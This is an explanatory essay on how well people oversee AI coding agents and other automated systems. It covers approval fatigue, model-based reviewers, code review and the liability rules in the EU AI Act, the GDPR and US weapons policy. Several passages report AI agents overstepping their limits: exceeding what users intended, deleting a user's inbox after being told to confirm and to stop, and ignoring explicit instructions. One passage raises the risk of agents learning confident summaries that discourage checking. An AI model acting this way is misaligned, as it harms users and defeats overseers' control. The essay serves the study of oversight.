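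Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. The reviewing model blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the model allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model blocked it | 137 | 800 |
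| Reviewing model allowed it | 6 | 110 |

As the bottom row shows, testers blocked about 5 per cent of the 116 dangerous commands that the model allowed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the model alone. People might be even less careful if they knew that a model had already reviewed the commands.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Reflexive approval could explain this decline. But Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when the dangerous commands appeared, so part of the decline may be because testers who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests.

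Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in showing that it can run safely with fewer interruptions. The testers were also working outside their own projects, so a bad command could not harm their own work. A programmer would probably look harder at a command that could erase her work, so 13.6 per cent is a doubtful estimate for ordinary use. But even if people at work caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54 per cent, far fewer than the model.

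The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand. The comparison also relies on another model's grading of the harm.

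### Harmless actions that the model blocks

A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent in the tester experiment, so the 89 per cent figure is hard to interpret without the share of harmless actions that the model blocks. Anthropic did not publish that share with its August results. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions taken by its own employees' agents, the first version of the model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Anthropic has since given the model more rules and more information about each project, which could have raised or lowered the rate.

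The same tests included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the model missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. These cases were harder than the planted commands because the danger depended partly on what the user had meant. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

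Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A user who performed like the testers would stop one or two of the 10. A model that caught 89 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones would stop about nine, along with 40 harmless ones. About four in five of its blocks could therefore be mistakes even though it rarely blocks a harmless action, much as friendly aircraft made up a large share of Patriot's targets. The calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different versions and kinds of action.

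Such mistakes do little harm if the agent finds another way to finish the task. The reviewing model could also be used as a filter, so that a person sees only the actions it blocks. A person who saw only the 49 blocked actions would find a dangerous one about every five or six requests, instead of once in every thousand. That should give people more reason to read the requests, but they would still have to refuse the dangerous ones.

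### When people write the rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a filter of this kind and two alternatives with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 that its tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

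One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
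| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with the reviewing model, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

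Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision for later. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15. Forbidding access to private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no required ones, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for it. They couldn't know what it would block when they wrote the rule, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

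It is unclear why they then approved more than the other groups. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already set limits. The comparison also leaves out actions their rules had already allowed or forbidden, which could have affected the result, although their approval rate was the highest for each of the seven actions separately. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how often they stopped an action.

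The reviewing model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants then approved 46 per cent of them. If the model had blocked the actions it flagged, as Claude Code's auto mode does, it would have stopped all seven, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the user's tasks required.

Yan's experiment lasted about 11 minutes and had no real consequences. Some participants may have approved an extra purchase because it seemed useful or because the money wasn't theirs. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a traveller may want $12 insurance that she hadn't thought to request. The high approval rates therefore include some changes of mind as well as failures to check.

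### Reviewing what agents produce

People also supervise agents by reviewing their finished work. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent can submit a proposed change, called a pull request, which a person reviews before it becomes part of the project. This is usually a consent arrangement, but the person makes one large decision instead of many small ones.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 such requests from AI agents between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last.

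In January, reviewers in the same projects approved agents' changes less often than people's, but by June they approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often, so they had not become more lenient towards everyone. The typical size of agents' changes stayed about the same. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, with reviewers inspecting work less as it became familiar.

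This could be right, but the researchers did not measure whether the code improved. Reviewers comment mostly when they find something wrong, so better code would produce both more approvals and fewer comments. The 2025 agents received updates during those months, and reviewers may also have learned to give them suitable tasks. If the code did improve, checking it less may have been reasonable, as Moray and Inagaki's objection implies. Reviews also took a median of 13.5 hours to arrive instead of 3.9, but this probably reflects time in the queue more than time spent reading.

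Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, avoided this problem by planting the errors. Thirty-six people who knew basic Python used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made an automatic check fail in another two, and had a silent error that the check didn't detect in the last two. The instructions warned that code could pass the check and still be wrong.

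Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Stronger programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent errors, compared with 17 per cent for beginners.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, such as by running an example or asking the agent to look again. But many of these extra checks could not have revealed the error. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the result should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could expose the error, and in 30 of those they recognised what it meant. A log of how often people test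 an agent's code would therefore overstate how well they supervise the agent.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and some errors were much harder than others. The result also conflicts with a study by Reichenbach and colleagues, in which students seemed to stay more careful after an early failure, even through as many as 20 correct diagnoses.

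### Reviewing code but not actions

Careful review of finished code can miss harm that an agent does while writing it. For example, an agent might send a password to a stranger and still produce excellent code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers on how they review agents' code and approve agents' actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

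Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. Heavy users of agents may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more freedom also did not add more safeguards to compensate.

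The survey relied on developers' descriptions of their own habits and did not record what they approved. Approving a request without reading it closely is also sensible when the action is harmless. The developers did distinguish between risks to some extent: 36 per cent said they often approved internet access or connections to other tools without close review, but only 21 per cent said this about requests to read passwords or other sensitive files.

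Some requests are difficult to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary command to build a program. If the project includes malicious code from elsewhere, the build may secretly read the user's access keys and change the computer's settings. The request shows only the command's name, so it fails the second of the five conditions for control, which requires that a supervisor understand an action well enough to judge it.

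### Stopping an agent that is already acting

People who approve more in advance depend more on being able to stop the agent later. Yan recounts a case from a Fast Company article in which a safety researcher at Meta had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to.

She had tried to set up a consent arrangement, but only through a written instruction, which a language model may follow thousands of times and then fail to follow. If the harness had enforced her rule, it would have held back each deletion until she approved it. She did what supervisors usually fail to do: she noticed what was happening, understood it and objected. Her veto still failed because the agent kept going after she told it to stop. An emergency stop should cut off the agent's access to its tools without relying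 on the model to follow an instruction.

Yan doesn't explain why the agent ignored her. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 56 in which an agent failed to follow explicit instructions. Sometimes the agent acknowledged the instruction and did the opposite. In other cases the session had grown so long that the software shortened its record of the conversation and lost the instruction. A user therefore can't assume that the model still has a safety rule given earlier in a long session.

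Even when a stop button works, the user may press it too late. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40 per cent of the losses were wholly or partly permanent. Public reports probably overrepresent serious losses, because few people write about mistakes they fixed quickly.

Their remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and corrected the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. The file system can't take back a password that the agent has already sent to someone. The user also still has to notice which changes are wrong, which people in Dissanayake's experiment often failed to do with a few lines of code.

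### Is human oversight being lost?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to agents, and add that the stream of approval requests wears down people's attention. They also warn of a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

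They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, they say, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't show that it won't happen. They argue from other people's research and don't measure the feedback loop themselves. The evidence for a loss of skill is also weak. In Dissanayake's experiment, frequent users of agents were neither better nor worse than others at fixing silent errors, though 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

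Anthropic's results support a more optimistic view that oversight is moving to a better reviewer. On this view, people's reflexive approvals matter little because a model that does not get tired now examines the dangerous requests. The tester experiment is strong evidence that the model catches obviously dangerous commands more often than inattentive people do. It is weaker evidence about actions that are dangerous only because of what the user wanted, and other researchers would need to repeat the comparison on people's own projects.

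Another possibility is that experienced users stop reading individual requests and instead watch the overall direction of the work. Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, as summarised by Wu and colleagues, show that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupt it more often. This explanation is consistent with Wu and colleagues' survey, in which developers said they intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, and much less often because it was about to run a risky command.

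More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Users who switch off approval can no longer object by refusing a request, only by interrupting, so they would interrupt more even if they objected no more often. Experienced users may also take on longer tasks with more to correct. And if users mainly interrupt to correct the agent's approach, they may do little to prevent a sudden deletion.

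A trial lasting several months could help distinguish these accounts. Researchers could randomly assign people to manual approval or automated review in their own work. They could also plant harmless test errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as a check on supervisors. They would need to record which errors people stopped, whether people stopped them before the action took effect, and how much real harm occurred. At the end, they could switch off the automated reviewer without warning.

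If people are losing the ability to oversee agents, they should catch fewer planted errors over time and do badly when the automated reviewer is removed. If that reviewer now checks agents' work better than people do, total harm should fall even when people catch less. If experienced users have found a better way to supervise, their interruptions should come before harmful steps more often than beginners' do. More than one of these could be true. For example, automated review might reduce harm this year while leaving people less able to notice when the reviewer starts to fail.

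### Checking and control

An automated reviewer can take over the checking of an agent's actions while people keep control, but only if people still decide what the agent may do. Claude Code users can forbid a type of action in every mode, or require the agent to ask each time before the few actions they most want to decide themselves. Someone who requires approval for payments and deletions still decides on each one, and will probably read a handful of requests more carefully than hundreds.

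Without such rules, she has little control over individual actions. She learns of an action only after the agent has taken it, so she doesn't know that it is coming, which is the first of the five conditions. She can still interrupt later actions, change modes or correct the damage. The reviewing model applies more than 20 types of blocking rule written by Anthropic. She can edit these rules, but if she never looks at them, Anthropic has decided for her what counts as too dangerous.

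The model also has to infer whether a user who asked an agent to "clean up" wanted files deleted, which it can't determine just by checking that a command deletes them. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. It also recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If a reviewer blocks an agent from publishing a confidential report on one website, the user wants the agent to stop trying to publish it rather than look for a safer website.

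After the reviewer has blocked repeated actions, auto mode also returns decisions to the user, who may have left the agent running for three hours and have little idea what it has done. Like Bainbridge's plant operator, she has to take over when the situation is already unusual. She could judge very little from the command alone, so she would need to see what the agent was trying to achieve, what the reviewer had blocked, and why.

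## Responsibility and law when a human is meant to object

Anyone who can object can also be blamed for not objecting. Suppose a clerk must check 400 bookings a day and has ten seconds to cancel each one. She lets a wrong booking through, and a colleague misses a flight. She could have cancelled that booking, but nobody could have checked all 400 properly. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether we judge her by that one booking or by the job her employer gave her.

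### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can take the blame for an accident over which she had limited control, and that this protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators wrongly concluded from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to judging them separately from the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored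 recurring faults.

Rules about handing over control can determine who is blamed before an accident happens. Elish explains that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misunderstood what was happening, and all 228 people on board died. Because the autopilot had worked as certified, only the pilots could be at fault under those rules.

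Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests the press did so partly because the operators could not have known about the error, and partly because investigators had spent months on it before the public heard about it.

She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. A few famous accidents can't show how often operators take unfair blame. Her concept also leaves open how much control someone needs before it is fair to blame them.

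### Control from a distance

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. A system can give right answers for a while without meeting this condition. The paper describes a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

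The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A weapon's programmers might know its limits but assume that its commanders will use it carefully, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Nobody then has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though several people supervise it.

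On this account, a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not have control, but someone far from the action may have it if she understood the system when she decided where and how to use it.

Tracing also helps assign blame. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make that check possible. If a pilot checks properly but an engineer has hidden a defect, the engineer is responsible instead of the pilot.

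### Negligence and deference

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of wrongly following a machine. In weak automation bias, a person doesn't consult accessible evidence that contradicts the machine. The paper calls this negligent when her role requires her to take care and a mistake could seriously harm others. In strong automation bias, she attends to the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway.

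Jovchevski and colleagues object to strong automation bias because the person relies on the machine usually being right instead of on reasons specific to the case. If a doctor sees signs of cancer but discharges the patient on a program's advice, the program's good record does not adequately justify the decision. The hospital kept a doctor in the process so that somebody would consider this patient. Jovchevski and colleagues even think such an error is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine that people had openly allowed to decide. The harm is the same, but the doctor's patient was relying on a judgement that nobody really made.

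Jovchevski and colleagues use the example of a loan officer to answer the objection that deferring is rational when people have little confidence in their own judgement. The officer tentatively considers an applicant creditworthy, but a scoring program rates the applicant as too risky. He follows the program, although he knows that its data contain too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the program. The example is persuasive, but it does not show that an officer without such a reason would be biased if he deferred.

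They also count evidence as accessible only if a person with the expertise her role requires could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. If an unreasonable workload prevents this, they do not call the error automation bias. This would excuse the clerk with 400 bookings. The implication for a supervisor who has almost nothing to do and stops paying attention is less clear.

### The supervisor's duty of care

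A natural reply to Elish is that supervisors who accept the role keep a duty of care, because other people rely on them to watch. The difficulty of the job doesn't excuse everyone who does it badly. The duty that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place on operators supports this reply, because someone who discovers that she can't do the job safely should say so or refuse it. But the reply is weaker if she had no way to discover the problem, or if her employer would have dismissed her for raising it.

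A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, tests both views. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was developing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

The case for blaming Vasquez is strong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Her account had been streaming a television show for the whole drive. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and its three-week training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. In a later test, a police officer driving the same car could see a pedestrian from 637 feet, nearly ten seconds away at the car's speed of 45 miles per hour. Vasquez looked up about one second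 before the impact.

The case against Uber is also strong. Its software could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators often encountered them. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one to run more cars. The NTSB found that managers rarely checked the videos of operators, but had still caught 18 people breaking the rules on phone use in less than a year.

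The Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But she would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching the road.

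Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish's phrase suggests. She chose to play the show and could easily have chosen not to, so the system's design does not excuse that choice. Suppose instead that she had put her phone away, and her mind had wandered for five seconds after dozens of uneventful trips on the same route. Almost anyone would eventually have such a lapse under those conditions, so most of the blame would belong to the company that relied on her never having one.

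Her fault doesn't reduce Uber's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. The company's software failed to respond to an obvious moral reason, the safety of people crossing the road, and its managers removed safeguards even though they knew operators broke the rules. Both Vasquez and Uber contributed to the death, but only she received a criminal sentence, so Elish's concern fits the legal outcome better than the question of whether Vasquez was at fault.

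### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places the legal duties of oversight on organisations rather than on the individual supervisor. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not military systems. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, and the oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and how autonomously the system acts. The article lists five things a supervisor must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

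First, she must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. She needs to know, for example, that a hiring program performs badly on foreign qualifications, but she doesn't need to know how the model calculates its answers.

The second requirement is that the person overseeing the system can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard on its own, since students who had learned about commission errors still made many of them. A company might claim that a paragraph in a manual meets the requirement, but that would not show that people can oversee the system effectively, which Article 14 also requires.

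Third, the supervisor must be able to interpret the output correctly. If a credit program gives an applicant a score of 80, a bank employee needs to know whether this means the applicant has an 80 per cent chance of repaying the loan or scored higher than 80 per cent of applicants.

The fourth requirement is the power to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. People may not use this power if doing so puts them at risk. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted tools for predicting criminal behaviour but preferred to use them because this reduced their professional risk. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system for monitoring prescriptions, may also be flagged as overprescribers. Warning these people about automation bias would not help, because they defer to the system to protect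 themselves.

Finally, the supervisor must be able to intervene or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping can be dangerous, as it would be for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, must design it to make all this possible. It must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify any that the deployer, the organisation using the system, should implement, and explain them in the instructions. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider.

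This division makes sense because a software company can't set a hospital's staffing and a hospital can't redesign the software. But neither article limits how many cases one supervisor may handle. The employer of the clerk with 400 bookings could give her training, formal authority and a working cancel button, and still leave her too little time. To object, a regulator would have to argue that her oversight was ineffective or that she lacked the necessary support.

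A veto arrangement could satisfy most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which generally requires the ability to override and stop a system but not approval before each action. The article sets no minimum time for objecting, though a period too short to use would be hard to describe as effective oversight. A veto would not be enough for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, because the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

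An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. There is therefore no record yet of how regulators enforce Article 14.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to some of the same decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

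European data protection regulators say in their guidance that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. They say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score predicting whether a loan applicant would repay, and the bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid the rules on automated decisions because it did not decide on the loan, and the bank might be unable to explain how SCHUFA had calculated the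 score.

Under the ruling, an automated score can still fall under Article 22 when a human step follows it. But the case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and did not settle how thoroughly an employee must review a recommendation from her own company's computer. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort decisions that people formally control.

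A veto is hard to reconcile with Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose a bank's program refuses 1,000 loans a week unless an employee objects, and she examines only half of them. The 500 she does not examine are solely automated decisions, because an unused power to object is not involvement in the decision. The 500 she examines could count as human decisions if her review was meaningful, but the bank could not prove this from the fact that she did not object.

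The bank could still make the other 500 decisions lawfully if an exception applied. If it relied on a contract or on consent, it would have to let applicants obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision. Applicants could then object after the decision, but only if they knew they had this right.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception available even when a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would not settle how much human involvement is enough.

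### Human judgement in US weapons policy

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 uses a more flexible test. Its 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The US government told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the right level could vary between weapons and situations, and that human judgement need not mean manual control.

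The Directive permits veto arrangements. It recognises "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves while an operator can intervene and stop them. It requires a special senior review for many autonomous weapons, but exempts operator-supervised ones that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, so long as they target objects such as missiles and not people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this description.

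The Directive can also allow a weapon without a veto if it passes the required reviews, because a commander may exercise judgement earlier, when deciding to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar argument by the legal scholar Mark Roorda that proper procedures for choosing targets can keep a weapon under control even if no operator is involved in the attack. They agree that control can be exercised before an attack, but doubt that commanders will always understand the weapon well enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can follow the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

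The Directive requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand, which address several of the failures behind the Patriot accidents. But the word "appropriate" lets the department judge its own compliance, so it can satisfy the policy on paper with little evidence that the operator could recognise a wrong target.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

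In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by computers, some stress that officials may depart from a computer's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches rely on abilities people mostly lack. Officials often can't tell good advice from bad, and they may override the computer in ways that make decisions less accurate or less fair.

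His second objection is that these policies can legitimise faulty systems. A government may adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable on its own because an official can supposedly correct it. An official who fails to do so takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that built it. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computed risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. This safeguard depended on judges giving a doubtful score the right weight.

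Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it proposes. A promise that staff will catch the errors would not be enough. The public could then review the agency's justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

One reply to Green's proposal is that people's ability to oversee a machine depends on the job. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, for example, were less likely to follow risk scores when the scores were wrong. This weakens any general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it doesn't refute Green's proposal, because an agency could use such evidence to meet the burden of proof.

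Another objection is that requiring proof only from the new system could keep a worse one in place, since officials also make biased and inconsistent decisions without computers. A fair test would compare the algorithm and its supervisors with the existing process instead of requiring them to make no serious mistakes.

A system may also include a person for reasons other than accuracy. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that respect for human dignity requires someone to exercise moral judgement and answer for decisions about life and death. This is a good reason to keep a person involved even if she catches few errors. But it does not support a person approving everything without thinking, because she is then not exercising moral judgement.

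### Measuring whether oversight works

Several proposals from 2026 are meant to let organisations test oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They say that, besides the person watching individual decisions, others should look for patterns over days or weeks and be able to redesign the system or the work around it.

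Measuring harm can give a very different result from counting the errors people catch. Suppose an algorithm gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and its supervisors reverse 20 of the wrong decisions but also 15 of the right ones. They have caught 40 per cent of the errors, but the number of wrong decisions has fallen by only 10 per cent, from 50 to 45. If the 15 new mistakes do more harm in total than the 20 corrected ones would have done, the supervisors have made the outcome worse.

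Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and monitoring whether they come to rely on it too much. He reports that in his own research, people relied increasingly on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. A test on the first day could therefore make oversight look much better than it will be after six months.

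This is a problem for Green's proposal, because an agency can't observe the effects of long use before it adopts a system. It could instead start with a limited trial, have people independently check a random sample of decisions, and require new approval before expanding. This would be slower and more expensive than appointing a supervisor, and someone would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable. But the checks would show the agency how often its supervisors miss errors, so it could no longer treat each miss as a surprise or as the supervisor's fault alone.
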